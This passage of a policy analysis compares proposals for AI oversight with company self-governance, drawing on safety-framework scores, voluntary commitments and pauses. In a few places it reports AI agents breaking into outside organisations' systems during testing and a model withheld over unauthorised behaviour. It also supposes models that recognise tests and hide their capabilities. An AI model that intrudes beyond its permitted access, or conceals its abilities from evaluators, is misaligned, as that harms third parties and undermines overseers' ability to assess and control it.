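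Congress had several AI bills before it by September, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists others that members had announced but not yet introduced. The table uses the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, because its sponsors have published the full text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors.

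The bill sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report on its models and on serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over the same period, must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce that judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

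The table's last column also draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Field | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁵ calculations, plus $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Models that reach certain benchmark scores. *Blank:* which benchmarks and scores | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for companies that earn and spend more |
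| Trigger | Six-monthly risk reports; a system card for each release that raises the risk | Release of a frontier model | Verifier's report at least every six months; yearly audit; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Access | Unredacted reports, the most capable models and answers to questions; since November, embedded evaluators | The model. *Blank:* records, staff and any right of access before review becomes compulsory | Unredacted records, staff and systems, by right |
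| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Cyber, biological and "other high-risk domains"; deception and evasion of safeguards | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds |
| Decision | An agency, or a court at the agency's request. *Blank:* which of the two | The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories. *Blank:* who has the final say | The commerce secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
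| Sanctions | Fines that rise with global revenue; a ban on further releases; limits on models already released. *Blank:* amounts | None at first, later exclusion from the US market. *Blank:* penalties for evasion | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; prosecution if wilful |
| Appointment and money | The company engages an evaluator, perhaps through a common fund. *Blank:* which agency, and its budget | Mostly industry money. *Blank:* who appoints the board | The commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary; the company retains a licensed verifier; fees cover only the registration of companies |
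| Appeal | Fast judicial review, as an option | *Blank* | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| Duration | *Blank* for evaluations; 60 to 90 days before a model may help build its successor | Up to 30 days | No approval before release; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| Lateness | *Blank* | *Blank* | Releases go ahead; the duty to retain a verifier waits for the first licence |
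| Displacement | State law stays unless the federal regime is at least as strong | *Blank* | Limits state law on frontier safety; becomes the only federal route for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk |

Filling in the fields shows differences that are not apparent from the slogans. For example, a hypothetical company might have spent $2 billion on AI in each of the past three years, earned $30 million in total and trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Amodei's framework would cover it fully because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier because of its small revenue, so it would have to submit reports but would not need an auditor or verifier. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic warns that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, such a model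 could fall below the bill's threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development and its use inside the company in an emergency. In this respect it is stricter than Amodei's June framework, whose remedies concern models that a company has deployed or wants to deploy.

The entry for lateness should include a calculation of when the first report could arrive. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment. Once an organisation with room for a client gets a licence, a very large developer has a year to engage a verifier, which must then report at least every six months. Even if the Under Secretary grants a licence on the day the rules come out, the first report may not arrive until two years after enactment. If no suitable organisation gets a licence, the developer's duty never begins.

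It also matters which existing powers and laws a proposal would displace. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch, and the company had to switch them off worldwide for about two weeks. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's standards body would leave that power in place, so the government could still act outside the agreed procedure. The FRONTIER Act would stop the federal government from using other powers to restrict models, but only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier safety. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

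### What the blanks decide

The Council on Foreign Relations article lists five issues that the FINRA-style proposals had not resolved: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The same outline could produce a useful or useless overseer, depending on how these issues are resolved.

An overseer's independence depends on who appoints and pays it. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in them. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, although critics worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities. Hassabis promises only that his proposed board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral describes the board as "majority-independent".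 Hassabis may have said so elsewhere, but a reader who relied on the press coverage would credit the proposal with a safeguard that is not in its text.

FINRA has never had to deal with findings that are national secrets. A test of an AI model could produce one by revealing a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every company's models would also attract foreign spies. If officials classify the findings, the public and other companies may learn little, which would weaken any design that relies on published reviews, as Amodei's does. If the body avoids dangerous subjects to protect its independence, a foreign government may discover a dangerous capability first.

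The article also expresses doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would readily accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. All three designs in the table cover only security or catastrophic risks. There are good reasons for a narrow remit, but a comparison can't then include fewer job losses among the benefits.

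Verifiers need both access and expertise. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, release by release and under confidentiality agreements. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a right of access to company records and staff, but that right is little use if they can't hire people who understand what they are reading, and most of those people already work for the companies.

Measurement is a particular problem for Hassabis's proposal because the oversight body would use tests both to identify frontier models and to decide whether they pass. Benchmarks stop being informative once the leading models all score near the maximum, and a certificate goes out of date when a company changes its model. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter and eventually using some that the companies have not seen. This would help, but there is still no settled science connecting a test score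 to the harm a model will do in use.

A field can also look complete when a key word in it is undefined. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to take "reasonable" steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would qualify as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Ya Libnan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does define its standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But two verifiers could agree about the danger and still reach opposite verdicts because one expected the model to cure more diseases. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks who would audit the companies' risk reports in Amodei's November outline and who would decide what they must contain. He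 worries that a company could otherwise satisfy the requirement with a report written only to meet it.

### Why not assume the best?

Some proposals leave blanks deliberately, and Amodei gives a reason for this in a footnote to his June essay. Anthropic found with its own safety framework that under a fixed list of requirements for future models, most of the compliance effort tends to go to things that turn out not to matter, while some of the largest risks are missed. A legislature can't revise a statute as easily as a company can revise its framework, so it may be wise to leave details to an agency. The specification should then record who will fill in the blank, by what procedure, and who will be lobbying them.

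An advocate will be tempted to fill the blanks in a proposal with whatever would work best. Each choice may look reasonable alone, but the combination is much less likely. Suppose there are five open questions, and each has a 70 percent chance of going the way the advocate hopes. If the answers are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The answers will probably be related, since the same legislators and lobbyists will influence several of them. That could raise the chance, but to no more than 70 percent.

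Filling a proposal's gaps with generous assumptions also rewards vagueness. A sponsor who admits that models may go on sale when a review runs late would do worse in the comparison than a rival who never mentioned late reviews. Assuming the worst about every gap is also a mistake. If Sacks had Hassabis's plan in mind when he attacked a "FINRA for AI" that would approve models before release, he was describing only the plan's later, compulsory stage.

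It is better to write out three complete versions. The strong version fills each blank with the best provision that the text permits and that a legislature could realistically enact. The weak version contains the least that would still satisfy the text. The likely version is a prediction, and each entry needs a reason. For Hassabis's standards body, they might look like this:

| Open point | Strong | Likely | Weak |
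|---|---|---|---|
| When review becomes compulsory | Within a year | After several years, or after a disaster | Never |
| What the body may see | The model, training records and staff | The model and whatever documents the company offers | A restricted version of the model |
| Who controls the board | A fixed majority with no industry ties | A public majority, some with industry ties | The companies that fund it |
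| What happens if a review is late | The release waits | The company may release the model but must disclose that the review is unfinished | The company releases the model and nobody outside knows |

The likely entry in the first row is based on current politics. Compulsory review would probably need a new law, and WLRN reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. The entry on access extrapolates from what companies allow now. The entry on the board assumes that FINRA's rule would carry over, as would the worry about its public members. The entry on lateness is closer to a guess, and better evidence would justify changing it. It assumes that companies would insist on a firm release date and that the body would want some protection from blame.

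Each of these versions is a different set of rules, and each will fall short in practice by its own amount. A strong statute with six inspectors may accomplish less than a weak one with sixty. The later steps therefore need an estimate of performance in practice (the P of the grid) for all three versions. Self-governance also needs a strong, a likely and a weak version, because the companies' own policies leave some details unspecified. Each specification should carry a date, since proposals change, as Amodei's did between June and November. If an advocate answers an objection by adding a right of access, that is a new proposal, and its costs and chances of adoption also need new estimates.

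It is best to compare each of the three versions with self-governance before averaging them. If all three would do better, the blanks can stay open without affecting the choice. If only the strong version would, changing one entry at a time can show which entry makes the difference. If that entry is the right to see training records, a legislator has a reason to vote for the bill when it includes that right and against it if a committee takes the right out.

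## Establish what self-governance does in practice

Once a proposal has a definite text, self-governance needs the same attention. The evidence includes the companies' safety frameworks and their conduct over the past few years. An estimate of S, how well self-governance performs in practice, has to rest mainly on that conduct.

### Three levels of evidence

Researchers can measure a company's self-governance at three levels: what the company has promised, whether it keeps the promise, and whether keeping it reduces the risk. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until it has filters that block such help. Anyone can read the promise in the company's framework. Researchers need dated records or a witness to learn whether the staff finished the test before the launch. To learn whether the filters work,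 they need people to try hard to get past them.

S* is what the promises would achieve if staff always kept them competently, so it depends on the grid's first and third levels. S depends on all three. Suppose the steps in a framework would stop 80 of every 100 unsafe releases if staff always took them, but under deadline pressure staff take them only half the time. Then S* is 80 and S is 40. If newer models recognise the tests and hide what they can do, the same steps might stop only 40 unsafe releases even when always taken. S* would then fall to 40 and S to 20, but a study of compliance would still find staff taking the steps half the time.

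| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | What the company has promised | Whether anyone keeps the promise |
| System card, or answers to a survey | What the company reports having done | Whether the report is true and complete |
| Tests by an outsider whom the company invites | How one model behaved in those tests | Training, internal use, and models the outsider never saw |
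| Evaluators working inside the company | Whether staff follow the procedures from day to day | Whether the procedures work |
| Incidents and near misses | That a safeguard failed | How often safeguards succeeded |
| Attempts to defeat a safeguard, or trials with and without it | How much the safeguard reduces one danger | Other dangers, and attackers with more time |

Embedded evaluators would do most to improve the evidence on compliance. In September 2026, Amodei offered to let them into Anthropic. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive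 information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Most existing research was done without such access, using documents that the companies chose to publish.

### What the companies have promised

When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared, only four companies had published a safety framework, and 13 others had promised one at a summit in Seoul that May. A year later there were enough to compare, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

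The 65 criteria come from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 50 percent if it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will" because it does not commit the company to act.

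Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent and the lowest was Cohere's 8. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none had committed to looking for kinds of danger that nobody had yet identified. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores look terrible partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to develop. A more useful figure is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median, and at least one AI company has already put each of those provisions in writing.

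The twelve are also the companies that kept their promise to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six others that signed the Seoul commitments and had published nothing, including Mistral, the leading European developer. If those six had scored zero, the median would have been 13.5 percent. The third-place score of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, also calls for caution because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI helped write its framework.

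None of these percentages can go into the grid. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework earned 34 percent of the available marks, which does not mean that it would stop 34 of every 100 unsafe releases. Stelling and colleagues marked whether a company described a process, and they acknowledge that the process could be bad. A company could earn good marks for defining a threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model.

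### Whether they keep their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up the next year. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft and to report what their models could and could not do. Nobody arranged to check whether the companies kept these commitments, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did so from outside the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

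They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

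The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the five companies that scored above zero each earned at most two of the three available points, which caps the average at about 21 percent.

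Wang and colleagues' method is too generous in some places. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but companies whose models generate neither got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Where a commitment was vague, they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

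A company can also keep a commitment without acting because of it. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, as they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. This doesn't affect S, which counts good conduct whatever its cause, but it would matter to someone measuring what the White House achieved by asking for the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected material on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged the grades.

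Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on their plans to keep very advanced AI under control, with no grade above a D+ and six of the nine failing. Small differences between these grades mean little. For example, OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text, because 2.28 is almost exactly on the boundary.

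This index mixes the three levels. The experts judged the wording of frameworks, the tests companies had run, and the models' results on safety benchmarks, so an overall grade can't show which of these lowered it. The institute also advocates for regulation. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI regulation, according to the list of news beside Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The panel's independence and the institute's decision to publish the evidence the panel saw provide some protection against bias.

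### What public scores miss

A weakness of these studies is that they mostly score what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues give a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so the same zero as a company that leaves them unprotected. A company may have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it also had difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

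If everything a company discloses is true, its disclosure score is the minimum share of its promises that it has kept. The score is the share of promises the company keeps, multiplied by the share of those it discloses. An average score of 53 percent could mean that the companies kept 53 percent of their promises and disclosed everything they did, or that they kept 80 percent and disclosed two-thirds of what they did. If some of the disclosures are false, the companies may have kept a smaller share of their promises than the score indicates.

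A better scoring sheet would allow three answers: confirmed, confirmed absent, and unknown. Suppose a company made 30 promises, and outsiders can confirm that it kept 16 and broke 4 but know nothing about the other 10. A yes-or-no study would count the unknowns as broken and give the company 53 percent. The result should instead be a range from 53 to 87 percent. The width of that range measures how much an inspector could add to our knowledge. Anyone who wants a single figure should explain why the unknown cases probably do or don't resemble the confirmed ones.

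Disclosure scores are also misleading over time. When a law requires companies to publish more, as California's now does, their scores can rise within a month even if they test their models exactly as before. A company that becomes more secretive will seem to have become more careless, whether or not it has. Many of a proposed overseer's inspections would also be confidential, so advocates who credit it with unseen work should accept that companies may do unseen work too.

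### Whether keeping the promises reduces the risk

Evidence on the third level is scarce, and none of these studies estimates how much the companies' practices reduce danger. The companies' own documents offer limited help because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out, many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to the harm it might do. Without that link, outsiders can't tell how much safer people are when a company passes all its own tests.

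A clean record is weak evidence that safeguards work, because disasters are rare with or without good safeguards. Suppose the companies' safeguards halve the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. That would be a great achievement, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would only rise from 82 percent to 90 percent, so ten quiet years would hardly show whether the safeguards worked. Near misses and deliberate attempts to break safeguards are more useful evidence because there are enough of them to count.

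The difficulty may also lie more in the technology than in the companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from the rules for sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six, but they also apply to some of the most capable and least understood systems. Rost cautions that his sample therefore can't show whether weak governance comes from the institutional design or the technology. If the technology is the main cause, an overseer will face the same problem.

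### Conduct under pressure

A promise is easy to keep until keeping it means losing money or a lead over competitors. A few cases in which companies had something to lose can therefore be better evidence of how self-governance works than a long list of indicators.

Several of these episodes count against the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its index, the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the index suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable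 replacement.

There are reasons for such a change. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and a pledge its managers would never have honoured gives the public false comfort. In the grid, dropping such a pledge lowers S* and leaves S where it was. The implementation shortfall shrinks, and the company's compliance record may improve because it has promised less. Anyone who measures self-governance by the share of promises kept will therefore count the weaker commitments as progress. Comparing successive versions of a framework helps, but Stelling and colleagues note that companies often revise theirs without explaining why, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a weakening.

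xAI supplied an example of both problems. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed itself to sharing evaluation results. A draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability were above them. When xAI published the final version in August 2025, the thresholds were gone.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. These were failures at the third level, because the companies' precautions did not contain the models, whatever the companies had promised. How the cases came to light is also evidence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced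 its part in it. Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, and then published the cases.

A simple count of incidents would be unfair to Anthropic, since a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. It would be better to compare how many runs each company examined and how long each took to tell the people affected. The incidents also support outside testing less than they seem to, because Meta's happened during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, after what Meta called a misconfiguration. An overseer that tests dangerous models, or hires others to do so, could make the same mistake, and an estimate of P should allow for it.

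The same year also produced the best evidence in the companies' favour. Besides its September training pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

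On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives Amodei's account of how the company is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and now trains its sensitive models on separate computers, where they are harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

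This went beyond anything Anthropic had committed to. Infobae had observed in September that the only step Amodei would take alone was to let outsiders watch, and that any real slowing depended on other companies. The February framework no longer contained the pledge to pause. S may therefore be higher than S* on this point.

How much Anthropic gave up is harder to say. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that the company also kept releasing products, including one new model ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and two more on 9 November. Investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Part of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that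 day for unrelated reasons.

### What a voluntary pause proves

A pause proves that a company can stop and that its managers will sometimes choose to. Outsiders can learn very little from it about how often managers stop when they should, because they can't see the times managers should have paused but didn't. A company that has paused three times may have had only three good reasons to pause, or it may have had thirty and acted on one in ten.

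A single pause is weak evidence that a company is careful. If a careful company pauses on 60 percent of the occasions when it should, and a careless one on 20 percent, then over ten independent occasions the careful company has a more than 99.9 percent chance of pausing at least once (1 − 0.4¹⁰). The careless company still has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A count of pauses would help, but only alongside the number of occasions when the company should have paused.

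Outsiders can also miss good decisions. Companies may delay models without telling anyone, and Amodei did not put a figure on the cost of holding back Mythos until months afterwards. But there is no reason to expect the missed good decisions to cancel out the missed bad ones, because a company has a motive to publicise a responsible delay and to keep quiet about a warning it ignored.

It would help to have a complete record of every time staff recommended a delay or test results came close to a threshold, and of the decision that followed. An embedded evaluator could keep this record and publish the totals without revealing anything about the models. Until someone does, a withheld product is better evidence than a postponed training run because it is easier to verify. Customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, though not whether OpenAI's own staff are using it. The Future of Life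 Institute's recommendations to OpenAI include assessing the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so.

A pause shows outsiders that a company's policy governs its conduct if the company named the trigger beforehand, for example by saying in March that a certain test result would make it stop and then stopping in June when the result came. A pause with no stated trigger may reflect equally good judgement, but nobody can use it to predict the next one. Anthropic did not name a trigger before its delay, and Amodei has not published a test for ending it. The company's 14-day waiting period is also hard to check from outside, because safety research is exempt and, as Tech Trenches notes, the company decides which research counts as safety.

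A company's motive for restraint matters when we predict what it will do next year, but not when we estimate its present conduct, because an unreleased model does no harm to the public whatever the reason. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead supports its strategy. Zvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it no choice in ways that aren't obvious.

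### The best, the average and the worst developer

Companies differ so much that self-governance has no single level of performance. The table compares eight developers using results from Wang, Stelling and the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | White House promises kept, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall index, June 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
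| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | None published | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, which is some evidence that the studies measure something real, though they draw on many of the same published documents. The scores can't be compared across columns. Anthropic's score in the second column is less than half its score in the first because Stelling and colleagues used a harder test. The order in the middle also depends on the method. Meta's framework scores a point higher than Google DeepMind's because it describes specific ways in which Meta's models could lead to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's has more phrases that leave the company free to decide later.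 On the broader index, Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta.

An average describes what a typical company does, and it depends on which companies are included. The average of 53 percent for the White House commitments includes Adobe and Salesforce, which do not build frontier models. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index average about 1.27, roughly a D+, but that average gives Mistral the same weight as OpenAI. An estimate of how much protection the public has should give more weight to companies whose models are more capable or have more users.

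The developer that governs itself best shows what is possible without an overseer. If Anthropic publishes a detailed framework and still keeps up with its rivals, the others can't easily claim that competition makes this impossible. A law that required only what Anthropic already does would add little at Anthropic, except some protection if the company changed its mind, and would add most at the companies near the bottom of the table.

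For a disaster that a single company could cause, the worst developer may matter more than all the rest. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 2 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 2.4 percent. Halving the risk at all four safer companies would lower this only to about 2.2 percent, while reducing the fifth company's risk to 0.1 percent would lower it to about 0.5 percent.

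That example assumes the careless company's models are at least as capable as the others'. In practice, the companies with the lowest grades are often some way behind. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index although the company did not have one of the ten most capable models at the time of selection. A careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful one with a model like Mythos, which was the first of its kind and came from the company with the highest grade. The conduct to look at is that of the least careful company among those able to build something really dangerous, and that group will change as the technology spreads.

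The proposal should determine which developers the comparison covers. Otherwise, an opponent of regulation can cite Anthropic's delay as though every company had delayed, and an advocate can treat xAI's missing model card as typical. If a bill covers only companies that operate in the United States, the estimate of S should cover the same companies, and any danger from developers beyond the bill's reach should count on both sides of the comparison. If the bill's main purpose is to restrain the least careful developer, S should describe that developer, and P should describe how the overseer would deal with a company that answers few questions. xAI, for example, took part in the Future of Life Institute's earlier surveys but did not return the one in 2026.

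## Project what would happen without the proposal

The record of the companies' conduct ends in 2026, but an overseer that Congress approves now would start work later. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the first verifier's report might not arrive until two years after enactment. A fair comparison therefore sets the overseer in late 2028 against a baseline forecast of self-governance at that time without the proposal. By then the models will be more capable, more companies may be able to build dangerous ones, and laws already passed will have taken effect.

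Even if the companies' habits stayed the same, a comparison based only on the present would mislead, because the number of unsafe models they develop could grow. Suppose the companies develop 100 unsafe models this year and stop 40 of them before release, so 60 reach the public. If growth in the number of companies and models raises the 100 to 200 by 2028, companies that still stop 40% will stop 80 and release 120. An overseer that stops 50% would stop 10 more than the companies this year, but 20 more in 2028.

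### The rule in official guidance

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guide to analysing regulations. The version in force is from 2003. OMB issued a new one in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the earlier text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) had instructed OMB to do this. The order also requires an agency to name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, but exempts regulations on national security. If an AI rule came with ten repeals, their effects would belong on the proposal's side of the comparison.

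The 2003 circular asks for the best estimate of how the world would look without the proposed rule. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, lists what it expects agencies to consider:

- how the market will evolve
- outside changes that affect the benefits and costs
- upcoming regulations from any part of government
- how far companies comply with the rules they already have

Agencies have not always done this well. Mercatus graded the baselines for 72 rules from 2008 to 2010, and the average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four rules had no clear baseline, and for another 15, the agency asserted one without evidence.

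The economist Whittington objected to the term "analytic baseline" in the 2023 draft because it suggests a technical answer that nobody would dispute. He preferred "dynamic baseline", which makes clear that the analyst is forecasting. An analyst can make a regulation look better or worse by choosing a gloomier or more cheerful forecast of what would happen without it, and publishing several forecasts lets readers see that choice.

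The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) counts only the costs and benefits that a new law adds to business as usual. (In 2026 the Commission announced changes to its approach that it will write into the toolbox gradually.) If a company already pays people to write its safety framework, an analysis of a bill that requires a framework should not count that expense as a cost of the bill or the framework as a benefit. Business as usual also has costs, and the toolbox lists monitoring, transaction and compliance costs under self-regulation.

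British ministries appraise proposals using the Treasury's manual, the Green Book, and an independent body called the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks how they apply it to new regulations. The RPC's *Counterfactuals* (2020) warns against assuming that conditions would stay the same if the government did nothing. A ministry that regulates a shrinking industry should allow for the shrinkage, and one that wants new police powers over drones should ask whether drones would cause more disruption without those powers.

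The choice of baseline can greatly change a proposal's estimated benefits. British officials once assessed a set of EU aviation rules against a baseline in which every other member state had adopted them and Britain had not. Airlines would then have had to ground their aircraft, so the rules appeared to save British business £9 billion a year. The officials had to redo the assessment with a baseline in which the EU rules did not exist. The sponsor of an AI bill could inflate its benefits in the same way by assuming, without evidence, that other countries would ban American models unless Congress passed it.

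### Duties that already exist

Double counting happens when an advocate credits a proposal with the effects of something companies must already do. Imagine a federal bill that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation. Its sponsor estimates that the first two duties would stop 15 unsafe releases in every 100 and that outside evaluation would stop 10 more. If state law already requires a company to publish and report, the bill adds 10, not 25. The figure is still 10 if the bill replaces the state law with equally effective federal duties. But if the federal version of those duties would stop only 9, the bill's net contribution falls to 4 (9 + 10 − 15).

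The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. The entries for the three states and the EU are based largely on CSIS's comparison.

| Source of the duty | Dates | What developers must already do | What a proposal could still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce catastrophic risks; report incidents, faster if they are severe; protect whistleblowers; disclose whether they used an outside auditor | Compulsory outside evaluation; power to shut a model down |
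| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident but no whistleblower protection | The same, plus whistleblower protection |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Much the same, plus compulsory outside evaluation | Power to shut a model down |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights; report serious incidents. A voluntary code describes one way to comply | Compulsory outside evaluation, which the Act itself does not require; cover for models that companies do not offer in the EU |
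| Product liability | Long established in US state courts; a new EU directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026 | Pay for harm that a defective product causes. US courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product | Anything that happens before someone is hurt |

A duty belongs in the forecast only from the day it takes effect, so the dates need checking. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, describes New York's RAISE Act as already in effect, while other reports give January 2027. The discrepancy doesn't affect a comparison set in 2028. But if the later date is right, anyone who used companies' conduct in 2026 to measure the law's contribution would be measuring companies that were still preparing for it.

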